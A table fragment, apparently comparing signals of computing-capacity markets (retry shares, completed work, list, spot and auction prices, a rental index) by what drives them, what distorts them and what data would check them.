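| Share of retries | Slow answers, timeouts | Changes in agents' software | Yes for retry loops | Request identifiers, outcome of each retry |
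| Completed useful work | Demand, success rate | Difficulty of tasks | Yes, if measured as unfinished tasks | Tasks started and cancelled, quality checks |
| List and contract prices | Scarcity, sellers' decisions | Announced steps, dates of contracts | No | Availability, contract length |
| Provider-set spot price | Long-term supply and demand | The seller's smoothing rule | Hardly | Interruptions, changes in the rule |
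| Auction spot price | Current scarcity | Bidding programs | Possibly, after a known supply shock | Capacity lost and restored, completed jobs |
| Rental index | Scarcity, choice of providers | Missing quotes, smoothing | Rarely | Individual quotes, index method |
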